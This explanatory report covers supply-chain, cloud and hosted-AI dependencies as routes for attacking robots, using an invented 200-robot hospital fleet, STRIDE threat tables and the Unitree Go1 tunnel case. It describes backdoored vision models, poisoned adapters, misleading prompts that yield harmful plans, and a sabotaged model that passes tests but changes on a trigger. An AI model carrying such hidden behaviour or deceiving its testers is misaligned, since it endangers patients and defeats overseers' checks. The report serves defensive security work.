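# Supply chain, cloud services and third-party AI services as attack vectors against robots

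## The outside parts and services a robot depends on

Few companies build a whole robot themselves. A commercial robot usually contains other firms' processors and sensors, runs software that outside programmers maintain, and takes commands and updates from rented servers. Newer robots may also rely on an AI model in another company's data centre for part of their planning. Each of these is a dependency, meaning something the robot needs that someone other than its operator makes or runs.

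An attacker who controls a part or service that a robot depends on may be able to control the robot without physical access to it. Security engineers call an attack through the robot's components or updates a supply-chain attack. Breaking into the servers that relay the robot's commands, or tampering with the AI model that plans its work, can do as much damage.

### From a tap on a screen to a moving motor

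Even a simple robot can depend on several companies. Kian, Ignatova and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)*, describe a system for Blossom, an open-source table-top robot that costs about $400 and, in their studies, guided students through exercises for anxiety. The student logs in to a web page on a laptop. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, hosts the page and the remote servers (the cloud back-end) that hold accounts, relay commands and store data. If the exercise calls for conversation, the system sends a request over the network to OpenAI's GPT-4o and receives a reply. GPT-4o is a hosted AI model, meaning that it runs on another company's servers. Another Amazon service turns text into speech.

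The web page then sends a command, such as to speak a line and nod, to a message broker. This server, which Amazon also runs, passes messages between apps, robots and the back-end. Software on Blossom's onboard computer, a Raspberry Pi, receives the command and controls the motors and loudspeaker. A completion or error message travels back the same way, and the page moves on to the next step.

Both the laptop and the robot open outgoing connections to the broker. A home firewall normally blocks incoming connections but allows outgoing ones, so the researchers could put the system in four participants' homes without changing anyone's firewall. However, the firewall doesn't protect the robot from commands that arrive through the broker, and anyone with permission to publish on that robot's channel can move it from anywhere.

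OpenAI's model supplies Blossom's words, but prepared activities determine most of its movements. In other designs, the outside model chooses the actions. The small robot in Guo and Li's *An Intelligent Cloud–Edge Multimodal Interaction System for Robots* (2026) sends speech and camera images to models in the cloud, which return a list of actions. A set of rules checks the list before the robot performs it. In tests, the rules rejected 90% of invalid combinations, such as two movements that cannot follow each other. The rules look for impossible plans, so a harmful plan made of permitted movements would pass. Guo and Li write that a production system would also need encryption, access control and security testing.

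Boston Dynamics engineers connected the company's four-legged robot Spot to Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and limited the model to five actions: sending the robot to a location, taking a picture, identifying an object, grasping it and putting it down. The model used camera images and a written to-do list to choose each step. Boston Dynamics' software handled walking, navigation and gripping.

That was a demonstration, but the later ER 1.6 model is now part of the visual inspection product that Boston Dynamics sells to customers, according to the company's *Product News*. Boston Dynamics writes that improvements to the model "automatically happen behind the scenes", so a customer's inspection system can change its behaviour without the customer installing anything.

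Google has since released a newer planner, which watches live video, plans a task and hands the movements to a second model (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). The planner can also call Google Search or any function the developer supplies, so text from still more outside parties may enter the plan. The second model is typically a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, November 2026) describes Google's latest VLA. When a VLA moves the robot, an outside model's output controls the motors much more directly than it did in the Spot demonstration.

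Once a plan reaches the robot, it passes through more software. Larger robots run many programs at once, and the most widely used open-source framework for connecting them is ROS 2. The ROS 2 documentation's *Basic Concepts* describes it as middleware, software that carries messages between other programs. Each program, or node, does one job. TU Delft's *ROS core concepts* gives the example of a robot that follows a ball, in which one node works out a steering direction from the ball's position and a motor driver node converts that direction into instructions for the wheels. Motor controllers then set the current in each motor. These are small circuits with their own firmware, the software stored in a device that starts and runs its hardware.

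The nodes on one robot may come from a camera maker, a university, a group of volunteers and the robot's vendor. The ROS 2 documentation calls its messaging "anonymous", meaning that a node can act on a message without identifying the node that published it. This makes parts easy to swap, but unless the builder adds protection, a motor driver will accept a steering direction from any program that can publish one.

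*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on AI-powered robots, divides such a robot into seven components. Perception turns sensor data into observations, planning turns an instruction into steps, a policy picks an action for each step, a control stage works out feasible motions, and the hardware executes them. Middleware connects these components, and outside infrastructure supports them. Each stage's output is the next stage's input, so a false observation or a bad plan can reach the motors as a normal-looking command.

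### Three groups of dependency

The dependencies along that path fall into three groups: the components the robot is built from, the cloud services it connects to, and the third-party AI services that do part of its reasoning.

The first group covers chips, sensors, firmware and software packages. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) reports a teardown of the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. The robot contained a Rockchip processor, SK hynix memory, FORESEE storage and a RealSense camera. Its software included a 2020 version of ROS 2 whose support had ended in 2023, more than two years before the report came out. Unitree itself made only some of these parts. A robot is also a network of components rather than a single computer. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) describes the dismantling of a MiR-100, a commercial mobile robot, which revealed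 several separate networks linking its sensors and actuators.

The second group is the services that the robot or its app connects to during operation: the cloud back-end, the message broker, the mobile network and the server that sends over-the-air updates (new firmware, software or model files delivered over a network). The G1 has a phone app, a web service, a broker, a relay for live connections and an update service.

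The third group is AI models, which can be downloaded or hosted. A downloaded model is a file of model weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. An operator can test this file before use and keep it unchanged indefinitely. A hosted model stays with its provider, which can change it at any time. The robot also connects to a hosted model, but the model belongs with the reasoning because it composes new commands, whereas a broker should deliver each command exactly as it received it.

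That difference affects how far an operator can trust the reply. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) maps a ground robot whose local server consults a hosted language model. The paper draws trust boundaries, which are lines that data or commands cross when they pass between parties with different levels of trust. One boundary encloses the local server and another encloses the robot. The hosted model sits outside both because the operator does not control its weights, its training data or the computers it runs on. The paper therefore treats the model as an untrusted adviser whose answers all need checking, even when nobody has attacked it.

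### Logins, certificates and signatures

A credential is whatever a person or machine presents to prove its identity, such as a password or a secret key. Authentication means checking that identity, and authorisation means deciding what the person or machine may do. A nurse and a maintenance engineer might both pass authentication on a hospital robot, but only the engineer should be authorised to replace its software.

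In the Blossom system, students log in before they can command a robot, and each robot has its own credentials, which permit only the messages its deployment needs. The researchers can revoke these credentials. A thief who copied one robot's credentials should get access only to that robot's channels. If a vendor gives every robot the same credentials, a thief who copies them from one robot can impersonate all of them.

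Machines usually prove their identity with a pair of keys, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner gives out. The owner uses the private key to put a digital signature on data, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party, issued by an organisation that both sides already trust. It lets a robot confirm that it has reached its vendor's server and not an impostor's, and the two can then encrypt their traffic. In a system like Blossom's, messages are encrypted between the robot and the broker, and again between the broker and the app. This protects them from eavesdroppers on the network, but they are readable on the broker itself, so an attacker who takes over the broker can read them.

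Code signing applies the same method to software. The vendor signs an update with its private key, and the robot checks the signature before installing the file. If anyone has changed even one character since the signing, the check fails. But a valid signature shows only that the file was signed with the vendor's key and has not changed since, not that the code is safe. An attacker who inserts code before the vendor signs, or who steals the private key, can produce an update that the vendor's robots will accept.

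### Why robots need more care than most connected devices

A compromised robot can hit someone, while a compromised office printer can leak documents or stop working. The American hospital group Mercy runs robots that deliver linens, medications and meals, and its *TUG Autonomous Mobile Robots* describes them steering around patients and visitors. Nagaraja and colleagues point out that a manipulated answer that would only mislead a chatbot user can contribute to a collision when a robot acts on it. Their example of a bad plan is a well-formed command to drive at maximum speed in a confined space. They worked from a diagram and did not test a physical robot, but their example requires only a missing speed check, not an exotic attack.

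One supplier also tends to serve a whole fleet, and often many customers' fleets. Moxi, a hospital delivery robot from the American company Diligent Robotics, has worked in more than 25 hospitals. According to AWS, whose cloud Diligent uses, data from the robots helps train new models, and Diligent then sends the refined models back to the robots. A tampered model that got into this loop could spread to many hospitals through the normal update process.

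Diligent told The Robot Report that all of Moxi's safety and autonomy functions run on the robot itself (*Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0*, 2026). This keeps a delivery going when the network drops, but it helps less against a bad update, which changes what runs on the robot. Limits that an update cannot alter have to be designed separately.

Robots can also stay in use after support for their software ends. Parkview Health's *Newest fleet of robots continue supporting safety and efficiency* (2024) reports that 11 new delivery robots at its Indiana hospital replaced a fleet that had been there since 2012. The ROS 2 version on the Unitree G1 had about three years of support. A robot used for as long as Parkview's first fleet would outlast several such versions, and someone would have to upgrade it each time or leave known flaws in place.

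Suppliers may not last that long either. Diligent's first Moxi robot stands on a wheeled base from Fetch Robotics. Zebra Technologies bought Fetch in 2021, was winding the business down by December 2025, and sold its robotics division to Skild AI in April 2026. According to The Robot Report, Fetch's customers were left facing uncertainty. Serve Robotics bought Diligent itself for $29 million in January 2026. Diligent designed the new Moxi so that it could switch to another base, but a hospital with the older model has to find out who now fixes security flaws in the Fetch base.

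Cars and some factory machines share all of these traits, but robots still differ enough from phones and printers to change the work of securing a robot.

### An invented hospital with 200 robots

The running example is an invented hospital with 200 identical delivery robots, far more than Parkview's 11 or the three Moxi robots at Children's Hospital Los Angeles. The large number makes the effect of a shared dependency easy to see. Each robot relies on the same six things.

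| Dependency | Who makes or runs it | Group | What it does during a delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light | A sensor company | Built from | Detects walls, beds and people |
| Firmware | The robot's vendor | Built from | Starts the hardware and runs the motors |
| ROS 2 packages | Open-source maintainers | Built from | Pass messages between programs and steer the robot |
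| Vendor cloud | The robot's vendor, on rented servers | Connects to | Checks logins, relays commands and sends updates |
| Downloaded vision model | An outside AI developer | Reasoning | Recognises doors, lifts and obstacles in camera images |
| Hosted language model | An AI company | Reasoning | Turns a request into a list of steps |

A nurse taps in a request for antibiotics from the pharmacy. The vendor cloud checks the nurse's login and passes the request to the hosted language model, which returns a plan: go to the pharmacy, wait for loading, take the lift, go to the ward. The cloud sends the plan to a free robot. The robot's onboard ROS 2 packages combine the plan with what the lidar and the vision model detect, and the firmware drives the wheels.

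The six dependencies differ in reach, meaning how many robots, and which functions on each, an attacker can affect by compromising one dependency. If the vendor issues separate credentials for each robot, an attacker who steals one robot's credentials can affect only that robot. An attacker who compromises the hosted language model could misdirect all 200 robots, but could not rewrite their firmware if the robots accept only a fixed list of actions. An attacker who controls both the vendor's signing key and its update server could affect every function that an update can change, on all 200 robots and on those at every other hospital that bought from the same vendor.

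## Listing a robot's dependencies, and why threat reviews leave them out

A threat model describes what could go wrong with a system, who could cause it and where they would get in. Engineers prefer to build one during design, when a missing check is easy to add. The hospital in the running example already owns its robots, but it can still use a threat model to decide what to ask the vendor, what to block and what to watch.

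The hospital first lists the robot's dependencies, then draws how data moves between them, marks where data passes from one party's control to another's, and asks the same six questions at each of those points.

### Making the inventory

Some of the hospital's six dependencies are too broad to check. For example, "vendor cloud" covers login checks, command relay and updates, which may run on separate servers with separate keys. A useful entry describes one part or service. It records the version, who makes it, who runs it, how it gets onto the robot or connects to it, and who can change it without asking the hospital. It also records what the robot does if that part or service becomes unavailable, and what an attacker who controls it could reach.

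Some of this information comes from a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a product and their versions. An SBOM describes what the vendor ships, so the hosted language model and other remote services need their own entries. The hospital can find some of these services by logging which outside addresses a robot contacts over a few weeks. The log will show the vendor cloud but not the hosted language model, which the vendor cloud contacts from its own servers, so the hospital has to ask about the model.

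An inventory taken on an ordinary working day also misses anything the robot needs only occasionally. Gong and colleagues divide a robot's life into six stages (specification, development, integration, deployment, maintenance and decommissioning), and it helps to go through the inventory once for each. Development adds the outside data used to train the vision model, and maintenance adds the update server and perhaps a technician's laptop. At decommissioning, someone has to wipe ward maps and camera images from the old robots, possibly a recycling firm the hospital has never vetted.

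The lidar company's firmware may contain code from another supplier, and each ROS 2 package may depend on a dozen others. No hospital can trace every chain of dependencies to its end, so a reasonable rule is to trace one level further wherever a single change could reach the whole fleet.

### Drawing the flows and the boundaries

The usual drawing is a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. An external entity is a person or system outside the designer's control. A process does something with data, a data store keeps it, and a data flow is an arrow showing data moving from one element to another.

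Nagaraja and colleagues drew two diagrams of their ground robot. The first shows only the main parties. The second splits the local server, which they call the edge server, into five processes: one receives the user's instructions, one assembles the prompt, one communicates with the hosted model, one turns the model's plan into robot commands, and one handles camera and sensor data. The server also has three data stores, for session memory, the robot's permitted skills, and the prompts and safety rules. The stores are easy to overlook because they only hold data, but an attacker who gets text into the session memory or the stored prompts just once may influence every later plan without further access.

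The two trust boundaries, one around the local server and one around the robot, have six crossings. Most of these crossings have a counterpart in the hospital.

| Crossing in the paper | What passes | Counterpart in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| User and local server | Instructions in, status reports out | Nurse and vendor cloud |
| Local server and hosted model | Prompt out, plan back | Vendor cloud and hosted language model |
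| Fixed camera and local server | Video in | None, unless the hospital connects its ceiling cameras |
| Outside information services and the local server or the model | Queries out, maps or other facts back | Any search or database service that the planner consults |
| Local server and robot | Commands out, status and sensor data back | Vendor cloud and robot |
| Robot and surroundings | Movement out, observations in | Robot and ward |

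The hospital can't copy the boundaries, though. Nagaraja and colleagues assume that one administrator controls everything on the local server. For the delivery robots, the vendor cloud does that server's job, and the hospital does not administer it. The hospital's diagram should therefore put the robots and the hospital network inside the boundary and the vendor cloud outside. The vendor's own diagram would put the cloud inside. Both diagrams are correct, but a hospital that adopts the vendor's diagram trusts the vendor cloud without checking it.

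A more serious gap is that none of the six crossings carries a software update. The diagram shows only a robot at work, so it has no arrow for the lidar arriving from its factory, the ROS 2 packages from their maintainers, or the vision model from its developer. It also treats the whole robot as a single process, so a part already inside the robot crosses no boundary and the method does not cover it. Drawing every delivery as a data flow, even one that happens once a year, would fix this.

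### Six questions at each crossing

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat, named after their initials.

- Spoofing is pretending to be another person or machine. A server that posed as the vendor cloud could send a robot to the wrong ward.
- Tampering is changing data, code or hardware without permission, for example by altering a destination on its way to the robot.
- Repudiation is denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise. If a robot delivers the wrong drug and anyone could have edited the logs, the nurse, the vendor and the AI company can all blame each other.
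- Information disclosure is exposing data to someone who has no right to it, such as a ward map.
- Denial of service is making something unavailable, for example by flooding the vendor cloud with requests until real ones fail.
- Elevation of privilege is gaining more power than was granted. A nurse's login that could also install software would allow it.

The questions that apply depend on the type of element. In the standard version, which Nagaraja and colleagues use as a reference, all six apply to a process. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to a data flow, and those three plus repudiation apply to a data store. Only spoofing and repudiation apply to an external entity.

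That last rule matters for suppliers because a hosted model is an external entity. The checklist therefore prompts a reviewer to ask whether the model's server is genuine and whether the provider could deny what it sent, but not whether someone has tampered with the model. Nagaraja and colleagues partly avoid this problem by examining each crossing as a whole, including the data that passes over it, so an unsafe plan counts as tampering with the reply. But there is still no separate entry for the sabotage that might have produced the plan.

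The table below lists threats at the crossing between the hospital's vendor cloud and its hosted language model. It adapts Nagaraja and colleagues' analysis of the equivalent crossing to deliveries.

| Threat | The trust it abuses | What an attacker gains | What would stop or limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | The vendor cloud trusts that the AI company's server is the one answering | An impostor's server writes the delivery plans | The vendor cloud checks the server's certificate and refuses to connect if the check fails |
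| Tampering | The vendor cloud trusts that the plan is a sound answer to the nurse's request | Someone on the network changes the request or the plan, or misleading text in the request produces a harmful plan | Encryption protects the connection. A separate program compares every plan with fixed limits on places, actions and speeds |
| Repudiation | The hospital trusts that records will show who caused a bad delivery | Nobody can trace a harmful command to its source | The vendor logs each request, plan and command as it passes, in a form that reveals later edits |
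| Information disclosure | The vendor trusts the AI company with everything in the request | Delivery times, ward layouts and the robot's safety rules, which the AI company may also store | The vendor sends only what the plan needs, and the contract limits how long the AI company keeps it |
| Denial of service | The fleet relies on an answer arriving in time | Robots stand idle because someone has flooded the connection or triggered long, expensive chains of model calls | The vendor caps the time and cost of each request and stores ready-made plans for routine deliveries |
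| Elevation of privilege | The vendor cloud trusts that a reply is only data, and that it asks only for actions the task needs | A malformed reply runs as a program on the vendor's server, or a plan uses a function that has nothing to do with deliveries | The vendor cloud accepts replies in one strict format, never runs them as code, and permits only the functions that the task requires |

The repudiation row is hard to fix because, according to Nagaraja and colleagues, the hosted service gives no cryptographic proof of which answer it generated. A log on the vendor cloud can record what arrived, but it can't prove that the AI company sent it.

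The vendor would have to implement almost all the measures in the last column. The hospital can ask for evidence that each one exists. It can also ask for a plan check that runs on the robot itself, which would still work if an attacker took over the vendor cloud.

Some of the six rows deserve more effort than others. Nagaraja and colleagues call the incoming plan the most consequential flow at this crossing, because the robot turns it into movement. For a fleet of 200, though, the malformed reply that runs as a program may be worse. A bad plan misdirects one robot on one delivery, but an attacker who controls the vendor's server could control every robot connected to it.

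The answers also change with the design. Moving the language model onto the robot would remove the network threats in the table, but it would put all the processing on one small computer. If the model calls other services while it plans, that exchange needs to be listed as a separate crossing, even though it isn't visible from the vendor cloud.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has a scheme that works well for recording what these questions reveal. It describes an attack by the first trust boundary it breaks, the method, the path through the system, and the final effect. Suppose someone has sabotaged the hospital's downloaded vision model so that it ignores beds with a certain sticker. The attack crosses its first trust boundary when the vendor downloads the file. The method is hidden behaviour trained into the model, the path runs through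 navigation to the wheels, and the effect is a collision. A team that recorded only the collision would probably look for a faulty sensor.

### How much of the research concerns suppliers

A hospital might hope to start from a published review and not a blank page. Gong and colleagues give the best picture of what those reviews contain. They sort security and privacy research on AI-powered robots into four layers, according to where a risk or defence comes in:

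- the foundation model, meaning the large general-purpose AI model and its files;
- the embodied system, meaning the robot's own sensing, planning and movement;
- the supporting ecosystem, which includes networks, cloud back-ends, outside tools and supply-chain components;
- governance impact, such as regulation and liability.

Gong and colleagues call this the F-E-S-G framework and use it to compare 17 earlier reviews. They classify two as covering only the foundation model and five as covering only the robot's body, so at least seven leave out the supporting ecosystem. They describe seven of the other ten as covering several layers incompletely, and they know of no earlier review that covers the whole system.

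Their own collection shows the same imbalance. A count of the entries in their tables puts 39 of the 96 papers at the model layer, 28 at the robot's body and 22 at the supporting ecosystem. Only three of those 22 concern a compromised supply chain. One covers a poisoned vision module inserted into a robot's software, another covers a malicious adapter (a small file of extra weights that changes a larger model's behaviour), and the third covers a trojanised package for SROS2, the security tools for ROS 2. The other 19 cover problems such as intercepted traffic, exposed services, privacy leaks and robots that mislead each other.

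However, the count of three papers in 96 understates the research on suppliers because of how the papers are classified. Gong and colleagues classify a sabotaged model file as an attack on the foundation model, because the sabotage is in the model. But if the hospital's vendor downloaded such a file, the hospital would have suffered a supply-chain attack. Eight papers in the collection compromise a model in some way. Including them all would raise the count to 11 of 96, which is probably too high, because one of the eight poisons the examples in a model's prompt and doesn't alter the model file.

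Liu and colleagues classify the same kind of attack differently. They sorted 58 attack records and 61 defence records, collected up to August 2026, into twelve attack surfaces. One surface covers models, data and the supply chain together, and includes any backdoor planted in training, regardless of what triggers it later. Another covers middleware, networks and external services. Anyone comparing the two surveys first has to sort their attacks into the same categories.

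Threat reviews do mention suppliers, but they have little to report about them. Liu and colleagues include the supply chain in their review, and some older and narrower works also cover it. A 2021 survey of trust in robots has a section on the supply chain, and a February 2026 survey of four-legged robots covers an attack through a software package. But only five of Liu and colleagues' 58 attack records belong to the group for ROS, network, multi-robot and supply-chain work that does not centre on an AI model. They call middleware and networking comparatively underexplored, and they warn that the number of papers on a subject measures researchers' attention, not the likelihood of an attack.

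### Why suppliers drop out

One possible reason is that reviewers examine only the robot itself. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) come close to doing this in *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem*. They write that humanoids differ from other machines partly because they depend on ordinary networked software and over-the-air updates, but their security model has no separate layer for update servers or parts suppliers. Its seven layers are physical parts, sensing, data processing, middleware, decision-making, applications and the social interface with people. They mention supply-chain attacks on the vision-language models that some robots use, but discuss these as attacks on a component of the robot.

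Nagaraja and colleagues' diagram extends beyond the robot's casing to the cloud and includes the hosted model. They still rule out poisoned training data and attacks on the model's supply chain, because the provider controls the data and the supply chain.

There is a decent argument for leaving hosted models out of a threat review. Every answer from the model is already treated as unsafe until something checks it, and a good check should stop a dangerous plan whether the cause is a mistake, a misleading prompt or a sabotaged model. But the check has to recognise the danger, and a sabotaged model could send medicines by a slow route, or to the wrong ward, using only permitted movements. It could also behave perfectly in every test and change when a chosen trigger appeared. The argument also applies only to hosted models. The hospital's vendor has a copy of the downloaded vision model and can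 test it, so lack of control is no reason to leave it out.

Another assumption in the study is that the attacker starts without privileged code execution, the ability to run programs with high-level permissions. A malicious firmware file or software package often starts with that ability because the robot's builder installed it. The assumption makes sense for studying outsiders who are trying to get in, but it excludes most supply-chain attacks from the analysis.

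The choice of search terms may also explain why reviews leave out these dependencies. Surve and colleagues searched four databases for "humanoid robot", "social robot" or "service robot" together with "security", "cybersecurity", "adversarial" or "attack". They found 530 papers from 2015 to 2025 and kept 89. Their search terms did not include cloud services, suppliers, packages or updates. They also excluded work on industrial automation without humanoid features, although factory robots may share parts and software with humanoids. Gong and colleagues' collection includes a 2021 paper, *Novel denial-of-service attacks against cloud-based multi-robot systems*, whose title contains none of the three robot phrases. Surve and colleagues' search would find it only if one of those phrases appeared elsewhere in the record or text.

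Better search terms do not solve the problem, however. Gong and colleagues searched for "cloud robotics", "supply chain" and "telemetry" and followed citations in both directions, but found only three papers on supply-chain compromise. Any search for robot papers must miss some relevant work, because researchers studying poisoned software packages have no reason to mention robots, even if robots use those packages. But there is probably little robot research on the subject too, since even a search that included "supply chain" found so few papers.

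Which topics look neglected also depends on which papers a review collects. About a third of the papers Surve and colleagues collected dealt with ROS or the messaging standard beneath it, while Liu and colleagues, who concentrate on robots with large AI models, found middleware neglected. Readers can learn little from either result about who wrote the middleware or how it reached the robot.

Researchers may also avoid suppliers' servers because testing them without permission can be illegal, whereas they can buy a robot and take it apart. Two cases in Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) suggest that this limits research on the servers but doesn't prevent it. One researcher found that a certificate from one Shark robot vacuum could be used to command others, and tested this on two vacuums he had bought. Olivier Laflamme found a flaw in the cloud service for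 Unitree's G1 humanoid and tested the full attack on two robots in one room. Both men learned something about the cloud through the robots, but neither case involved inspecting how the company builds its software or protects its signing keys, which a supply-chain review needs to cover.

Limited access probably explains why there is little evidence about suppliers' internal practices. It explains less well why reviews omit the connection between robot and supplier, because researchers can study that connection with their own equipment. The suggestion that researchers fear the law remains a guess. Nagaraja and colleagues give lack of control as their reason, not legal risk.

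The last possible reason is how the security industry records flaws. The main public list is CVE, which gives each known vulnerability an ID number. If CVE covers products better than online services, a reviewer who relies on it will see too few cloud flaws. The cases in the Modern Robotics & A.I. article loosely fit this idea. The article gives two CVE numbers for the G1 attack and three for flaws in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 robot dog, but none for the Shark flaw, which the company fixed on its own servers.

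That is weak evidence, because the Shark flaw may have a CVE number that the article doesn't mention, and the G1 attack received numbers even though it relied partly on a cloud flaw. To settle the point, someone would have to compare CVE's rules on hosted services with a list of cloud flaws that did and did not receive numbers.

CVE has another limitation, which is better documented. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, a post about an earlier attempt to catalogue robot flaws, quotes CVE's own description of its list, in which each entry then had a number, a short description and references, but no information on risk, impact or fixes. From such an entry for a software library, a hospital cannot tell which of its robots contain the library unless its inventory also names it.

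### What the December 2026 database counts

The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, published a newer catalogue on 2 December 2026. It is an open database of known flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the catalogue's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

Of 1,134 assessed records, 897 (79.1%) describe flaws that an attacker can use over a network or from nearby, for example by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only eight describe flaws that require touching the hardware. The other 229 presumably require some existing access to the machine, such as a login or a file that someone opens. In a narrower set of 255 records specifically about robots, 167 (65.5%) describe flaws that an attacker can use over a network without a login or any user action. The group also judged that 81 of the 255 could seriously affect physical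 safety, though it stresses that this is its own analysis and not a count of proven attacks.

The security company VicOne helped build the database. The researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7 organise the community's event, the Robotic Hacking Village, and VicOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* shows that the company also handles vulnerability reports for robots as an authorised issuer of CVE numbers. Anyone can check the counts in the open database, so VicOne's involvement is no reason to doubt them. The safety judgements are less clear-cut, and it would help if someone without a business in robot security repeated them.

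The figures are a good argument against relying on locked doors and fences to protect a robot. They don't measure supply-chain risk, mainly because they describe how an attacker reaches a flaw, not whose component contains it. A mistake in a vendor's own web page and a mistake in a library that the vendor downloaded can both count as "over a network". Separating the two would require each record to name the faulty component, its maker and the robots that contain it.

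Many supply-chain attacks also involve no flaw that such a database would record. For example, a malicious update signed with a stolen key installs as designed, so there may be nothing to enter. Some supply-chain flaws that do get an entry may fall outside the 897. Most vulnerability databases use a scoring system that normally counts a flaw as local if an attacker exploits it by getting someone to open a malicious file, even if the file came from the internet. A flaw exploited through a malicious model file could be scored that way.

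Vulnerability counts also leave out how many robots each flaw affects. A flaw in a research robot with ten owners adds one to the total, and so does a flaw in a cloud service that commands a hundred thousand machines. The Shark case gives an idea of how many machines one record can cover. In one day of watching a single Amazon cloud region, the researcher counted the serial numbers of over 1.5 million vacuums. Roughly 674,000 of them responded in a way that suggested they had the command feature, though he did not take them over.

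The hospital can still search the database for the lidar, the ROS 2 version, the vision model and every other entry in its inventory, and repeat the search when new records appear. If it finds a match, it can ask the vendor about that specific flaw. No match means only that nobody has published a flaw under that name.

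## Checking hardware parts, firmware and built-in remote access

Much of the hospital's inventory depends on what the vendor has disclosed. To find out whether the robots match it, the hospital can take one of the 200 out of service and run five checks in order:

1. Take the robot apart and identify its parts.
2. Compare the firmware's component list with the files on the robot.
3. Record what the robot contacts when it first goes online.
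4. Try to install unsigned and outdated firmware, which the robot should refuse.
5. Ask who holds the keys that sign its firmware.

The teardown comes first because it shows which chips hold firmware, which determines what the later checks have to cover. Vendors sometimes change parts between production batches, so it is better to test one robot from each batch. A hospital without the right engineers can hire a security laboratory. Either way, the hospital should get the vendor's written agreement, since opening a robot may void its warranty.

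### Parts, ports and files

A robot may have to be opened before its electronics can be inspected. When Mayoral-Vilches took apart the Unitree G1 humanoid, no electronics were visible until the chest cover came off. The hospital's team should photograph each circuit board, note the maker and model of every chip that stores or runs software, and list every socket. Chip markings are limited evidence, because a counterfeit chip can have a genuine label and a chip altered at the factory looks like any other. Few hospitals could detect either problem, so most have to rely on the vendor to buy its parts carefully.

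The ports are easier to check. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, examined Unitree's Go2 robot dog and found that anyone with a USB cable could copy or overwrite its entire storage, because the robot didn't check who was connecting. An attacker could obtain the passwords and keys stored in the software and install an altered version that survived a restart. A lock on that port and a signature check at start-up would have blocked the altered software. Delivery robots spend hours unattended in corridors, so the hospital should ask about every port that can load software.

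Next, the team compares the files on the robot with the vendor's software bill of materials. It should look especially for remote-access programs missing from the list and for passwords that every robot shares. Encryption can make this harder. The G1's configuration files had two layers of encryption, although Mayoral-Vilches found fixed keys that allowed decryption away from the robot. A vendor that encrypts its files can still give a customer's laboratory a readable copy.

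### The first connection

For the third check, the team again logs the addresses the robot contacts, as it did for the inventory, but this time on an isolated network and before anyone creates an account or changes a setting. It then leaves the robot idle for several days. The team needs to explain any connection that stays open while the robot is idle, because someone may be able to send commands through it.

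If the traffic is encrypted, the log shows where data went and how much, but not what the data was. Mayoral-Vilches needed a closer analysis to establish that the G1 was sending sound, images, location data and the state of its motors to outside servers without notifying its owner. A remote-access program may also make no connection during the test and connect later, so the team needs to inspect the files as well, as the best-known case of undocumented remote access in a robot illustrates.

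### The tunnel in the Unitree Go1

Unitree's Go1, a robot dog released in 2021, sold in the United States for less than $4,000. Two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, found CloudSail on it, another Chinese company's service for managing equipment that is hard to reach. According to *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a notice from AHA!, a hackers' group that can issue CVE numbers, CloudSail started when the robot did and could create a tunnel, a private connection that gets through a firewall because the robot opens it from inside. The documentation that came with the robot didn't mention CloudSail.

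SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reports that anyone with a valid key to the tunnel service could open any connected robot's control page and watch its cameras without logging in. If the owner had not changed the factory password, the key holder could also take over the onboard computer and from there try to reach other machines on the owner's network. The service's records showed that 1,919 devices had connected, but only two were active when the researchers looked. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* adds that robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon could have been vulnerable at some point.

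The attack worked because owners trusted Unitree, Unitree trusted the tunnel company, and the robots accepted connections from anyone who had the key. Unitree could have prevented it by leaving the service off until an owner turned it on and by requiring a separate credential for each robot.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the official record, gives the flaw a severity score of 6.6 out of 10, or medium. AHA!'s notice prints 6.1, but the ratings it lists give 6.6 under the standard formula. Axios called the flaw critical. The score is only medium because the key is treated as hard to get. The record rates the damage an attacker could do with the key as high in every category. The formula also doesn't account for how many robots one key can reach. Because of the medium rating, a hospital that fixed only "high" and "critical" flaws would have left the tunnel in place.

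According to AHA!'s timeline, Unitree received a Twitter message about a suspected backdoor in December 2023, more than a year before the fix. Makris and Finisterre published their findings on 21 March 2025, and AHA! writes that Unitree cancelled the key two days after the report. Unitree dates the change to 24 March and says that it shut down the tunnel service completely on 29 March. AHA! still advised owners to disable the program, because a new key would have reopened the same route.

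Makris and Finisterre called the tunnel a backdoor and wrote that installing it without telling users "can be seen as malicious". But Makris told Axios that the tunnel might have been a deliberate surveillance tool or just "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming".

In a statement printed in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, Unitree called the problem a vulnerability rather than a backdoor and said hackers had illegally obtained a management key. It said the tunnel company issued, stored and checked that key, so its loss had nothing to do with Unitree's own security. According to Unitree, the service was meant to let customers control their robots remotely, and its terms of use mentioned the risks. Unitree also argued that it had hidden nothing, because owners could log in to the robot and see the files. It added that Go1s are offline by default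 and that its later models never used the service.

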